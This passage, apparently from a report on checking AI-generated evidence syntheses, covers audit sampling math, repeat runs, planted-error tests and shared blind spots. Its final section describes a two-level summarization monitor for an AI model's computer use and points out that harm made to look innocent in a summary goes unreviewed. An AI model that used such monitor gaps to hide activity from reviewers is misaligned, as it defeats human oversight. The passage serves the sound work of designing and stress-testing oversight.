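If a share *p* of nodes is wrong, an auditor who checks *n* nodes at random has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of finding at least one error. With 2 percent of nodes wrong, 149 checks give a 95 percent chance. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error they check. If they recognise only a share *s* of errors, *ps* replaces *p* in the formula.

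| Share of nodes that are wrong | Checks needed if the auditor recognises every error | Checks needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

These figures apply to large trees, such as the one with 11,111 nodes for 100,000 reports. The treatment tree has only 111 nodes. If two of them are wrong, the auditor has to check 86 nodes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two.

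Each check at the bottom level also requires reading ten reports, so 149 checks in the larger tree would require reading over 1,300. An auditor can save time by comparing single claims with the passages in the record, but this will not reveal findings the AI failed to quote.

If 149 random checks find no errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than about 2 percent of the nodes are wrong. Any remaining errors may still matter a great deal. The final node is only one of 11,111, and a random audit will probably miss it, so someone should always check the last few nodes. An opponent who chooses what to check can focus on the verdicts that the conclusion depends on most.

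### Repeating the synthesis

Building a second tree with different clusters tests whether the conclusion depends on the grouping. The designer should also rerun the tree with the original clusters, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose five runs with the same clusters put the chance that the treatment works between 78 and 82 percent, while five new groupings put it between 55 and 85 percent. The grouping then matters, and the judge can look for the clusters that produced the extremes, though the comparison does not show which grouping is right.

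Changing the random starting point may not be enough to test whether a result is stable. PARIS gives a collection of papers a quality score, which depends partly on how the papers group by shared references. Cruz and colleagues regrouped one collection from 100 random starting points, and its score of 81.9 out of 100 moved by at most 0.4 points. The score fell to 74.0 when they linked papers that shared two references instead of three, and to about 64 when they used a different kind of citation link.

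Repeating the work with a different model, search or workflow can also expose omissions. In the MetaSyn experiments, the final lists from twelve such combinations together contained 75.7 percent of the right articles, compared with 51.2 percent for the best single combination. About a quarter of the right articles were on none of the lists.

### Planting known errors

The designer can measure what share of errors the process catches by planting errors in a test copy of the reports or the stored verdicts and counting how many the debaters, judges and auditors find. Neither an audit nor a repeat shows this share.

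Suppose checkers find 30 of 40 planted errors (75 percent) and 15 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors, and about five remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 60 to 86 percent.

The result depends on which errors the designer plants. A program can catch an invented number by searching the report and failing to find it. The same search would not catch hospital deaths listed under a 90-day heading, because those numbers are in the report. The designer should measure the catch rate separately for invented numbers, misplaced results, swapped causes and outcomes, and missing findings. The errors in the four meta-analysis studies are a good source of realistic examples.

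### Errors that the auditor shares

All three checks fail if the people or models that carry them out would make the mistake they are checking for. In the audit formula, *s* is then zero, so the auditor has no chance of finding the error, however many nodes they check. New clusters don't remove a shared bias either, such as the one from the faulty blood test. A designer who trusts the test won't think to plant an error in it.

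An AI reviewer may share a blind spot with the system it reviews. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewer agents often also work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a paper is consistent with itself and miss errors made earlier. If provenance records name the blood-test kit used in each report, someone who doubts the kit can find all the verdicts that depend on it. But the doubt has to come from outside the tree, for instance from a laboratory that tests the kit.

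### Layered summaries of AI activity

Anthropic has used the same structure to help people review what its AI does. In October 2024 the company released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer. A single click on a website may be a harmless test, while thousands of clicks may defraud an advertiser, so a monitor that judges each interaction separately can miss the harm. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a system with two levels:

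1. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions.

A human reviewer starts with the second-level report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The citations show what the model based its conclusion on, and the random sample can show whether the model chose unrepresentative examples. The model had a list of known kinds of harm and instructions to flag anything else that was clearly harmful, and it flagged some dangerous behaviour that was not on the list.

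Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The second level was harder to assess because its reports contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable in practice but give no figure. In their procedure, a reviewer opens the original interactions only after a report raises concern. This is a good way to catch false alarms, but if a report makes harmful activity look innocent, nobody reads the interactions behind it.
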